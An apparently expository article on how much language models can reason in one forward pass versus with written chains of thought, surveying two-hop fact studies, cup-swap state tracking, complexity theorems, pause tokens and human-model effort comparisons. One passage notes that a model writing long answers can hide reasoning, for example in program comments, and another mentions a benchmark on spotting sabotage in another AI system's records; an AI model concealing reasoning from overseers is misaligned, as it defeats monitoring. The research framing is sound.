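Balesni and colleagues wanted a test that a model could not pass by remembering the answer. They invented 693 pairs of linked facts about made-up people, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then trained existing models further on these facts, including Meta's Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also contained the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts and then had to answer questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

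All the models could recite the separate facts, and most of the time they could combine them if they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues then tested whether the models failed because the facts were stored in the wrong order across the layers. They trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second into layers 12 to 24, but this didn't help. They note that if order were the only obstacle, facts spread at random over the layers would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should have been around 50% even without this training. They guess that the model learns Hay in two unconnected forms, one as an answer to produce (Russ's spouse is Hay) and one as a thing to look up (Hay was born in Showing), and that it can't use the first form to look up what it learned about the second.

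However, Llama 3 8B got some of the answers right when the two facts appeared in the same training document or both in the prompt. It also had some success when only one fact was invented. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes say who created Scala. Across 17 sets of this kind it scored about 20%, compared with 65% when asked for the second fact alone. It could not have seen these combinations in training, so this is good evidence that models can do two lookups in one pass, though the scores also suggest that they often don't.

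Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested whether models could combine real facts, and tried to remove shortcuts. One question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might get this right because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often occur together, or because the United States is a common answer. They excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training, and cases where a model could guess. On the remaining questions, called SOCRATES, the best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the hidden step was a country and 5% when it was a year. Both kinds of question have two hops and fit in the same number of layers, so the number of layers cannot explain the gap. It must come from how the models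 store countries and years, or from how often their training text required them to use each as an intermediate step.

Another kind of test leaves out memory by putting all the facts in the question. In experiments from 2025, Allen-Zhu told models when three people were born, then told them which of the three shared a birth year with each of three more people, and asked when someone in the second group was born. The whole problem is seven short sentences. He had trained the models himself, each on a trillion tokens and with up to 8 billion weights. All of them could repeat a birth year that the text stated directly. Guessing gets the two-hop question right 33% of the time. Only the 8-billion-weight transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared once 500 tokens of unrelated text came in between.

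This result looks worse than the one Balesni and colleagues got from Llama 3 8B when the facts were in the prompt. Training may explain the difference. Allen-Zhu tested his models right after training them on a trillion tokens, while Llama's developers used about fifteen times as many and then trained it further to follow instructions. He concludes that developers should put simple reasoning examples into the training data early, so he treats the weakness as a problem with the data more than with the design.

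Larger models do better. In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported results on questions like the one about Tesla, which join facts that a model already knows. Without writing any steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Adding a third hop cut Gemini's success rate by a little under half and Opus's by more than three quarters. This decline doesn't look like a hard limit, since a model that simply ran out of layers after two hops would get almost no three-hop questions right.

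*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) takes up the idea that a network can hold a fact in two unconnected forms. As a remedy, it proposes looping, or reusing the network's layers, because a looped network has to represent an item in a way that works both as an output and as an input. The researchers report that their looped models combined facts reliably. They call the proposal heuristic, and it would still need to work in large models trained on ordinary text.

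### Three minutes of human time

Two-hop questions are a narrow sample of what people call reasoning. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and 18 co-authors, including Greenblatt, tested a much wider range in a larger 2026 study, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge, the use of software tools and questions relevant to safety. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

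To put such different questions on one scale, the researchers asked how long each takes a person who has a calculator, paper and pencil but no language model. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of that time. The model's time horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5.5's was about three minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days.

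As a check, Ward and colleagues used a second scale that involves no people. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini tried each question eight times, and they recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. By this measure, GPT-5.5 without written steps can answer questions for which o3-mini needs about 1,500 reasoning tokens, and the figure doubles every 437 days. The evaluation organisation METR had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models may write out their reasoning. The two trends were similar until GPT-4, and since then most of the progress has come from written reasoning.

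The study drew several objections. One is that many of the human times are estimates. The researchers had data or ran small trials for some benchmarks, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate how long a person would need for the others. With only the measured times, the doubling time hardly changes, at 349 days, but the interval widens to between 166 and 1,883 days.

Another objection was that the headline result includes few long tasks. One critic found only one benchmark with tasks that take people more than half an hour, in which a model has to spot sabotage in another AI system's records. That may explain why Opus 4.7 did well on questions that take people under a minute and on those that take an hour, but badly on those that take five minutes. Ward and colleagues replied that they have more long tasks but left most of them out of the headline figure, because a model that writes a long answer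 can hide reasoning in it, for example as comments in a program. They said that including those tasks, or leaving out any one benchmark, changes the trend little. The critic accepted this but noted that resampling the same tests cannot show what a different set would have given.

The replies support the trend better than they support the three-minute estimate. The critic puts the uncertainty for a single leading model at about 20 seconds to about an hour. Ward and colleagues extrapolate to about 25 minutes by 2030, but the headline set has almost no tasks in that range.

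Some of the success also comes from memory. The benchmarks include pure recall questions, and the researchers acknowledge that their number is an imperfect measure of reasoning. The number could also be too low, since models trained to write long chains of thought may do badly when forced to answer immediately.

### What people do in a glance

The human times in that study include work with pencil and paper, so they don't measure what a person can do in one go. We can estimate that roughly from the speed of nerve cells. A cell takes several milliseconds to respond to its neighbours, and a person needs about half a second to recognise a face or understand a word, so a signal can pass through something like a hundred cells in a row before the person responds. Cognitive scientists have long used this calculation to argue that quick judgements must rely on very many cells working in parallel.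 A layer does not correspond to a nerve cell, so we can conclude little from how close a hundred is to the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B.

What people can do in a glance is easier to compare. In half a second they can recognise things, grasp words and recall that seven eights are 56. Few could multiply 17 by 24 in that time, or get from Tesla's age at death to radon, the element with that atomic number, even if they knew both facts. If the estimates above are anywhere near right, GPT-5.5 can do far more before it writes its first word than a person can in a glance. But one reader of the study reported that, without written steps, the model cannot reliably play a children's game in which players count down and replace the multiples of seven with another word.

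This uneven profile is roughly what the theory predicts. A person adding 64 numbers in their head does 63 additions, one after another, and a list of 128 takes about twice as much work. A network that adds in pairs needs six rounds for the first list and seven for the second. Problems that split into parallel parts, or that draw on stored knowledge, should be easier for a forward pass than for a person, and problems with long chains of dependent steps should be relatively harder. People and a forward pass would therefore not be complexity-equivalent, in the sense used in the multiplication example.

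It is harder to establish whether a model takes the same steps as a person. A person who gets from Tesla to radon has thought of 86 on the way and can say so. Yang and colleagues looked for this hidden step in the models' vectors and found it more often in the kinds of question that models answer well, which suggests that models reach at least some answers through it. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models do the first lookup in earlier layers and the second in later ones, and describes a process closer to intuition. A model could, for instance, gather weak evidence for several answers at once without ever settling on 86. If the second lookup depends on the first, it has to come later, but a right answer alone does not show that the model did two lookups.

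## What does writing out intermediate steps add?

A single forward pass has a limited number of layers, but a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers runs many passes in a row. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. The model reads each token of it back as input, so later passes can use results written in earlier ones.

### Following a ball through twelve swaps

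Suppose a ball starts under cup 2 of five, and someone swaps two cups at a time, twelve times:

| Swap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups swapped | 2, 5 | 1, 3 | 4, 5 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 5 | 1, 4 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 2, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Ball is now under | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

A model that works step by step receives the first two rows and writes the third. At swap 6, it looks up the last position it wrote (cup 3) and the next swap in the list (cups 1 and 3), then writes 1. This takes only a few layers, and the work is the same for every swap. But the model has to keep its place in the list. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) makes that harder with a version in which nine out of ten swaps repeat the one before. In some of its chains, it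 also labels the swaps so that each written step can identify the current one.

A model that has to answer at once gets one pass through its layers, say 80 of them. That is enough for twelve swaps, whether the model handles one swap per layer or merges them in pairs. Merging takes four rounds (12 swaps become 6, then 3, 2 and 1), or 21 layers in Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 construction. But each merge is harder than a written step, which only has to track the ball among five possible positions. When the network merges swaps 5 and 6, it hasn't yet computed where the ball will be by then, so it has to work out what the two swaps do to every cup, and five cups can be rearranged in 120 ways.

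If the model writes the positions, it runs twelve passes, or 960 layers in sequence, and each further swap adds another 80.

### What the theorems establish

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that the number of written tokens works much like running time on an ordinary computer. Their measure of running time is the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. For an input of length $n$ and a chain of about $t(n)$ tokens, they showed that

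$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The left side means that a transformer that writes $t(n)$ tokens can solve anything a Turing machine solves in about $t(n)$ steps. The right side means that it cannot solve anything that needs more than about $t(n) + \log n$ cells of tape.

How much a chain helps therefore depends on how fast it grows with the problem. A chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so that doubling the input adds a fixed number of tokens, adds very little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem where it would help. A chain that grows in proportion to the input is enough for every regular language, including the cups problem, where the model writes one token per swap. It is probably not enough for every language with phrases nested inside phrases, because that would require a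 faster parsing method than any now known. If the chain's length can grow as a fixed power of the input's, the model can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, including the problems about linear equations and if-then rules that are probably beyond a single pass.

In the proof, each written token records what the Turing machine did at one step, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To write the next token, the transformer needs the symbol now under the machine's head. It works out the head's position from all the past moves, then uses attention to find what the machine last wrote there. But attention averages numbers instead of adding them. If the head is at cell 3, the average move is 0.3 after ten steps and 0.15 after twenty, so the same cell gets two different values. To fix this, the network also keeps 1 divided by the number of steps,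 which gives the pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05). These point in the same direction, so normalisation, a standard operation that rescales vectors to a common length, makes them identical and lets attention match them.

This construction makes assumptions that real models do not quite meet. The number of bits used for each number in the network must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. Attention must divide its weight equally among the best-matching positions and give the others none. Each position may attend to earlier positions but not to itself, and the network must be able to normalise a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole. The upper limits, on the right side of the formula, hold even without the last three assumptions.

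Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar result through circuits. They proved that a transformer with $T$ written tokens can compute anything a circuit of $T$ gates can. The model writes the value of one gate per token, after the values of the gates that feed it. To compute "(A or B) and not C" when A is 1 and the others are 0, it writes 1 for "A or B", 1 for "not C" and 1 for the whole expression. Each pass only has to look up one or two earlier values. Here the numbers in the network can have a fixed number of bits, as they do in practice, but the vectors must get longer as the input grows, so the theorem describes a separate network for each input length.

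When a transformer computes with a fixed number of bits, writing out intermediate steps provably lets it solve more problems. If it answers at once, it stays within AC⁰, the class of circuits without threshold gates, and so can't track an arbitrarily long series of rearrangements of five objects. It can do so if it first writes a chain of steps as long as the input.

Some problems are shaped like trees. To answer which US state's highest mountain is the lowest, for example, a model has to find each state's highest mountain before it can compare them. Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, proved that about $n$ written tokens are enough for such a problem with $n$ parts, while a number proportional to $\log n$ is not, under the usual conjectures. A deep transformer can solve the same problem without writing, in one step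 per level of the tree, because it handles all the questions on a level at once. However, its depth must grow with the tree. With a chain of thought, one small network can handle trees of any depth, but it has to work through the parts one after another.

### One long chain or many short ones

A developer with spare computing power could have a model write one long chain or take a vote over thousands of short ones. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compared the two on graph connectivity, where the model sees a list of links and has to decide which of two target points connects to a starting point. They proved that one chain of polynomial length can always solve this, while a majority vote over chains of constant length does barely better than chance on large graphs, even if the number of chains is polynomial in the graph's size. A short chain adds only a constant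 number of passes, so it stays within TC⁰, and a vote adds one threshold gate to count the answers. The proof assumes that TC⁰ does not contain every problem that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

This theorem covers only chains of constant length. To study longer ones, Mirtaheri and colleagues treated a chain as a search that finds the neighbours of one point per step. On two separate paths of 100 links each, the search always finds the answer in 99 steps, but with 49 or fewer it is right only half the time. On graphs with repeated forks, they proved that a search cut somewhat short can require exponentially many repetitions to compensate for the missing steps. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that transformers are limited to such a search, so the exponential gap is proved only for a simplified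 account of how transformers work.

In experiments consistent with this, they trained four-layer transformers on graphs with forks and dead ends. Some learned to write only the shortest path to the target, and others to write out the whole search, including the dead ends. On the largest graphs, the models that wrote out the search were always right and could always give a valid route. The models that wrote only the shortest path never produced a valid route, because they could not tell in advance which fork was right. They did about as well as a random walker, which would find the shortest path once in 768 attempts.

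Developers train reasoning models to write long chains, and one result bears on how the models learn to do so. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model that had learned fairly short chains and trained it further on its own successful attempts. After four rounds, the share of valid routes on medium-sized graphs rose from 21% to 92%, and the chains got longer, although nobody had shown the model the longer method. The same trade-off appeared in three open reasoning models with 32 billion weights each. These models needed about a thousand tokens to do better than chance, but once the chain was long enough, using further tokens for parallel attempts helped more than lengthening the chain.

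### Swaps in trained models

The theorems don't settle whether trained models need written steps to track the cups, or whether they use them. Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to combine rearrangements and to do other tasks thought to be serial. Networks that had to answer immediately needed a great many layers or failed, while those that wrote out steps succeeded once they had a few layers.

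Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested 25 open language models with up to 14 billion weights on a puzzle much like the cups puzzle. The models had to track four lettered boxes through 2 to 24 swaps and give the final arrangement. Without written steps, the best model solved 58% of the problems with two swaps, but with four or more swaps, even the models that could track the boxes in writing averaged 4.1%, about the same as guessing (4.2%). With written steps, the best model solved 99.7% of the problems with 24 swaps.

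Depth cannot explain the failure at four swaps, since merging four swaps takes 13 layers in the 2025 construction and many models of this size have 32 or more. The models had not learned to merge, though networks can learn it when training requires it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025), the study behind MIT's account of the grouping procedure, found that models trained on swaps either merged from the start or first used whether the number of swaps was even or odd to rule out half the arrangements, then merged to choose among the rest.

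Better models still need to write out intermediate steps on a harder version of the task. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights two successive rearrangements of five items and asked for the result. The model got 3 of 100 right without written reasoning and 96 of 100 with it.

Lee also tested ten current models on documents in which five people swap rooms up to 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five of the longest documents right by reasoning in text, but five of the ten models got at most one. Sonnet used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps and 27,661 for 1,000, a nearly proportional increase, as expected if it works through the list. GPT-6.1 Sol's count rose only six and a half times, from 2,389 to 15,534. The gaps between models are too wide to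 be chance alone, even with only five documents per length. Lee, who works at a company called Attractor Dynamics, was testing an alternative to written reasoning.

These results leave open whether the answer depends on what the model wrote. Xin tested this by replacing one state in a model's own chain with a wrong arrangement and letting the model continue. The largest models continued from the wrong state and gave the answer that follows from it 97 to 100% of the time. The smallest Qwen model did so only 16 to 18% of the time, mostly because it could not track the boxes reliably. Hardly any model went back to the correct state. So on this task the answer depends on the written chain, although this does not show whether chains generally reflect a model's real reasons. Xin expects the dependence to weaken on short problems as models learn to solve them without writing out the steps.

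### What each step costs

Each step can pass on only a single token, which holds about 17 bits. That is enough for the cups, since the ball's position takes less than 3 bits and the order of all five cups takes 7. A larger state needs several tokens, and models tend to write far more than the minimum. In Lee's tests, Sonnet wrote about 28 tokens per room swap, and the 27-billion-weight model wrote about 240 per rearrangement. Results that a pass doesn't write down stay in the cache, but later tokens can use them only in higher layers, which is the same obstacle as in the two-hop questions.

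The model also writes its errors into the text. If the model in the example writes 4 instead of 5 after the second swap and makes no other mistake, it finishes with the ball under cup 2 instead of cup 3. Only a second mistake can cancel the first, because two different positions remain different after any swap. A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right would therefore complete 1,000 swaps without an error only 37% of the time, and even at 99.99% it would fail about one time in ten. Lee's 27-billion-weight model followed every rearrangement correctly in all of its tests with 32 rearrangements, in 6 of 8 tests with 128, and in 1 of 4 with 256.

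Errors in the chain do less damage on some tasks. Xin cites an experiment in which Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal inserted errors into models' chains for mathematical problems, and larger models lost much less accuracy than smaller ones. A wrong sum usually conflicts with numbers that are still in the question, so a model can detect it and recalculate. The model would have to redo every swap from the start to detect a wrong box position.

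The chain also takes time and money. Doubling its length takes about four times as much attention work, and the model can't write the second half until it has finished the first. Sonnet took a median of 136 seconds and about 33 cents for each 1,000-swap document. Lee then had the same model only list who swapped with whom, working on separate chunks in parallel, and used an ordinary program to apply the swaps. That took 10 seconds and 15 cents, and every answer was right.

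### Tokens that say nothing

If a chain helps by giving the model more passes, its content might not matter. Some evidence supports this. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that models do better with steps even when the worked examples in the prompt contain wrong reasoning. Researchers have tested the idea more directly with tokens that have no content, called pause tokens or filler tokens. For example, the model might get fifty dots between the question and the answer. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) credits Goyal and colleagues (2024) with introducing a special pause token and showing that it can improve reasoning.

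Unlike written steps, dots only add room for parallel work. Twelve dots after the list of swaps give the network twelve more positions at which to compute, and later positions can read the results. But a dot doesn't carry a result back to the first layer, so the longest series of dependent steps is still 80 layers. The extra room matters because the work in a pass grows only with the square of the text's length, and a problem that needs more parallel work than that doesn't fit in the pass without extra positions.

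In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) proved that this room lets transformers compute more. With a fixed number of bits per number, transformers can compute only part of AC⁰ without pause tokens, but all of it with enough of them. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, transformers with pause tokens can compute all of TC⁰. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) showed that these results depend on the number of bits and the depth, and hardly at all on the type of attention or the length of the vectors. Adding more pause tokens does not take a transformer beyond TC⁰, but combining them with layers that run in a loop does, if the usual conjectures are right.

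Filler produces modest gains in actual language models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested several large open models on questions with known intermediate values. When the question required adding two facts, fifty dots raised DeepSeek's score from 21.1% to 24.1%, and fifty counting numbers raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. A Qwen model with 480 billion weights improved slightly on a task about the positions of letters and not at all on addition. Filler placed before the question did not help, because the mask hides the question from it. These gains are far smaller than the jump from 3 to 96 out of 100 that written steps produced in Lee's test. The tasks differ, but one would expect this gap if the model lacks serial steps.

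### How far ahead a model plans

A chain of intermediate steps would add little if the model had already worked out the answer before it started writing. Several studies have found that a model's internal vectors predict its final answer early in the chain. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, argue that this holds only for easier questions, and only roughly. On twelve kinds of task, they trained small add-on networks to predict the final answer from the vectors at each point of a chain, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained themselves.

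When the model had to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list, predictions of the answer stayed near 50%, the level of chance, until it had counted the last digit. They then rose above 90%. On graph connectivity, predictions became reliable only after the chain had traced a complete path. On knowledge questions and some mathematical ones, the earliest vectors contained some information about the answer, but predictions from them were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to reply without a chain. The vectors also did not reliably predict the length of the chain.

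A failed prediction doesn't prove that the information is missing, since the add-on network may be unable to find it. But on the counting and connectivity tasks, the models also scored near chance when they had to answer at once, so it is unlikely that they had the answer and the add-on missed it. Xu and colleagues see this as support for the theoretical limits on transformers. That goes too far for the even-or-odd task, which lies within TC⁰. Li, Liu and colleagues found that a single-layer network can learn this task without a chain, but London and Kanade found that two-layer networks seemed unable to learn it without pause tokens, so the result must depend on details of the network or its training. Either way, a 64-layer model that cannot do the task at once has not learned a method that its depth allows.

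The early hints are useful in practice because they show when a chain is unnecessary. Xu and colleagues used them to let Qwen3-32B skip the chain on 16% of a set of common-sense questions, and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.03.

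## Is a written chain of thought like human step-by-step thinking?

People also need a series of steps to multiply 17 by 24 or to follow a ball through twelve swaps, and some talk to themselves as they go. Psychologists often distinguish two kinds of thinking. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* describes System 1 as fast, automatic and reliant on mental shortcuts, and System 2 as deliberate and effortful. Davidson (2026) notes in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* that computer scientists have borrowed the distinction. They liken language models that answer at once to System 1, and reasoning models to System 2.

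### How people think a problem through

Deliberate thinking is slow largely because each step has to wait for the one before. Someone who works out 17 × 24 in their head by the school method has to remember 340 while finding 68, then add the two. Working memory holds only a few items, so it is easy to forget the 340 before it is needed. Almost everyone needs pencil and paper for 317 × 248.

Research from the laboratory of Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, suggests that people mostly don't think in words, even though much of their step-by-step thinking feels like silent speech. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) summarises the evidence. Brain scans show a language network, a set of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes that responds to language and little else. Mathematics, inductive reasoning and unfamiliar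 problems activate a different set of regions, the multiple-demand network.

Brain scans show which regions are active during a task, but not which ones the task needs. Studies of people with aphasia, who have lost some or all of their language through brain damage, can test whether reasoning needs language. In 2026, Fedorenko's laboratory concluded from studying such patients that logical reasoning does not depend on natural language. Words may still help, as when a person silently repeats "three forty" to remember the number, but reasoning does not seem to consist of them.

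Being written in sentences doesn't make a model's chain of thought the counterpart of human thought. It is more like notes on scratch paper, though a model depends on its notes more than a person does. A person can hold a number like 340 in mind without words, but a model has to write it down before its first layer can use it.

A model's computation isn't in words, since its layers work on vectors. In MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, Andrea de Varda, a researcher in Fedorenko's laboratory, points out that chains often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. He infers that the real computation probably happens in an abstract, non-linguistic form, much as it does in people. This is a guess about both models and people, but it suggests that the words of a chain are a poor basis for comparing them. The amount of work each does is easier to compare.

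### Seconds and tokens

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) compares how long people took to answer each problem with how many tokens a reasoning model wrote before answering the same one.

There were seven kinds of problem:

- arithmetic written in digits
- arithmetic written in words
- syllogisms, such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C"
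- formal logic, where the solver judges whether statements are consistent
- relational reasoning, such as working out who is tallest from a few pairwise comparisons
- intuitive judgements about what caused an event in a short story
- ARC puzzles, in which pairs of coloured grids illustrate a transformation that the solver has to infer and apply to a new grid

The main model was DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and five other open models gave similar results.

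Within each kind of problem, models tended to write longer chains of thought for the problems that took people longer. Davidson reports correlations from 0.34 to 0.89, and Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report an average of 0.57. Arthur reports 0.27 for the relational problems, which is below Davidson's range, so the accounts disagree about the weakest correlation. Squaring the average suggests that chain length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times from one problem to the next.

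When effort is averaged within each of the seven kinds of problem, the correlation between people's effort and models' effort is 0.97. Arithmetic took the least work for both, and ARC the most. This number is the more striking one but the less informative, because the seven points are very far apart and almost any measure of effort would rank a short sum below a grid puzzle.

Nobody designed the models to match people. Developers rewarded them for correct answers during training, and Fedorenko calls the convergence "really quite striking".

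### Does the match hold up on other tasks?

People may take longer over long questions because they have more to read, while a model may write more because it restates more. Arthur controlled for this in an experiment on abductive reasoning, or choosing the best explanation for some evidence. Each of 120 people read the beginning and end of 40 very short stories and picked the better of two explanations for what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at the renaissance fair, and the ending is "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The right answer was that his phone rang during a performance, and the other choice was that he jumped up in front of everyone.

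Arthur chose this task because its stories contain no cue to how hard a problem is. The form of a syllogism can be such a cue, so a model might have learned to write more about certain forms without searching any harder for the answer.

Item length correlated strongly with response time (0.67). After Arthur removed its effect, the correlations between people's times and the chains of seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when told to think step by step, while DeepSeek-R1, which was developed from it, reached 0.33. With only 160 problems, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports a match between the chains and human response times, but it is weak evidence that training a model to reason produces that match.

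Arthur also found that people and models struggled with the same stories. People chose correctly 82.5% of the time on stories that R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong, which is slightly worse than guessing between two options. Arthur takes the shared errors as evidence that the models were reasoning and had not memorised the answers. They may also mean that some of the official answers are debatable.

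Davidson tested judgements that have no correct answer. He showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. He set the difficulty in advance. The choice was easy when one post contained a racist slur and the other a mild insult, but when both contained the same slur, people had to consider something else, such as the topic or the replies. People took about 31% longer when the slurs were the same, and six models' chains of thought were 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 306% (a small Qwen model) longer.

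For single decisions, the correlation between the time people took and the length of the models' chains was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the results within each of the 28 possible pairings of seven types of language. Averaging removes the noise from slow readers and distracted participants, but it also removes the differences between individual cases. The models tracked which types of case people find hard, but it is much less clear that they tracked which individual cases people find hard.

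Hu and Wang varied reasoning effort directly by running two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven kinds of problem, leaving out ARC. The match with people hardly changed, and the correlation between kinds of problem was 0.89 each time.

But the setting hardly changed the length of the chains either, and on arithmetic it made almost no difference. Under Hu and Wang's own method, an unchanged match would then be uninformative. They still conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort, and that the setting only caps it. That might be true, but a setting that adds almost no effort can't show what extra effort would do.

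Their results on arithmetic are more useful. They compared easier and harder versions of the same kind of sum, for example with and without carrying (27 + 15 against 21 + 15). The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were in digits but not in words, and the larger model's chains showed the same pattern. This is closer to evidence about method, since carrying is a step in a particular procedure. The evidence is still weak, because an effect that is significant in one format but not the other may not really differ between them.

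Hu and Wang also cite an earlier experiment on distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate the chains of a larger one. The smaller models still wrote long chains, but their average correlation with people's times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The larger models' closer match with people seems to depend on how they learned to reason, not only on how much they write.

### Hard problems may just be hard

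Marin Dujmović compared birds and cars in a reply in PNAS to argue that two systems can show correlated behaviour without sharing an algorithm. A bird and a car both take longer to reach a more distant town, but they travel by different mechanisms. Similarly, adding five numbers takes more steps than adding two by almost any serial method, so a correlation across problems of different sizes is little evidence of which method either system uses.

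De Varda and colleagues largely accepted this. According to Hu and Wang's summary of the exchange, they defended the match as a robust fact about how much effort each problem takes and did not claim that it extends to the algorithm. In the terms introduced with the 17 by 24 example, they claim something like complexity equivalence and leave strong equivalence open. Their position is defensible, but weaker than the MIT News article's statement that the match shows one way in which reasoning models think like humans.

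Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that the study assumed, without showing it, that the tokens caused the models' success. When they changed the effort setting on the larger GPT-OSS model, accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote long chains for "2 + 2 = ?". They suspect that models have learned to be wordy and don't spend effort where a problem needs it.

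Hu and Wang's check weakens the first part of this objection as well. If the setting barely changes how much a model writes, unchanged accuracy is weak evidence about whether the writing matters. Better evidence comes from the tests of swaps and rearrangements, where models that failed without written steps succeeded with them. De Varda and colleagues replied that the chains are linked to accuracy and reflect what makes problems complex.

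The suspicion that these chains are wordy has more support. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models sometimes write tens or even hundreds of times more than other models on trivial problems, for little gain in accuracy. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) finds that models often reach the correct answer partway through a chain, keep writing, and sometimes end up with a wrong one. The length of a chain therefore depends on when the model stops writing as well as on how much work the problem took.

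### Giving up and carrying on

People and reasoning models both have to decide when to stop, and they do it differently. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed data from the PNAS study by comparing attempts at the same problem. If harder problems take longer for everyone, comparing different problems mostly measures difficulty. Holding the problem fixed makes it possible to test whether longer attempts succeed more often.

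In about 4,100 human attempts at 400 ARC puzzles, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle. For the models, failed chains of thought were roughly 50% longer than successful ones. Puzzles that took people longer still tended to get longer chains, though the correlations for five models were only 0.16 to 0.30.

Many of the people who failed seem to have given up early. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Models tended to keep writing when they were failing. Their failed chains on these puzzles contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful chains of the same length. On relational problems, the failed chains were more repetitive.

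Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between models that solved a puzzle and models that didn't, after allowing for how much each model usually writes. The pattern also held for intuitive judgements, but when Wang analysed the relational problems separately, successful attempts were longer for both people and models. Each model made only five to eight errors on those problems, so that exception is weak evidence either way.

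Wang's finding is good evidence that models and people follow different rules for when to stop, but it doesn't show whether the steps they take before stopping are different. Their incentives also differ. An online volunteer has other things to do, whereas the training that MIT News describes rewards a model for right answers, so the model loses nothing by continuing unless developers also penalise length. People with a large prize at stake might persist and fail much as the models do.

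DeepSeek-R1 also resembles human readers in some ways and differs in others when given sentences that are hard to read. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, tested it on garden-path sentences, which lead a reader to a wrong first interpretation ("The horse raced past the barn fell"), and comparative illusions, which sound fine until one tries to say what they mean ("More people have been to Russia than I have"). R1 wrote longer chains for these sentences than for ordinary ones, as one would expect from a human reader. But it sometimes got stuck in long loops on simple control sentences, which human readers don't do.

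### What would show the same steps?

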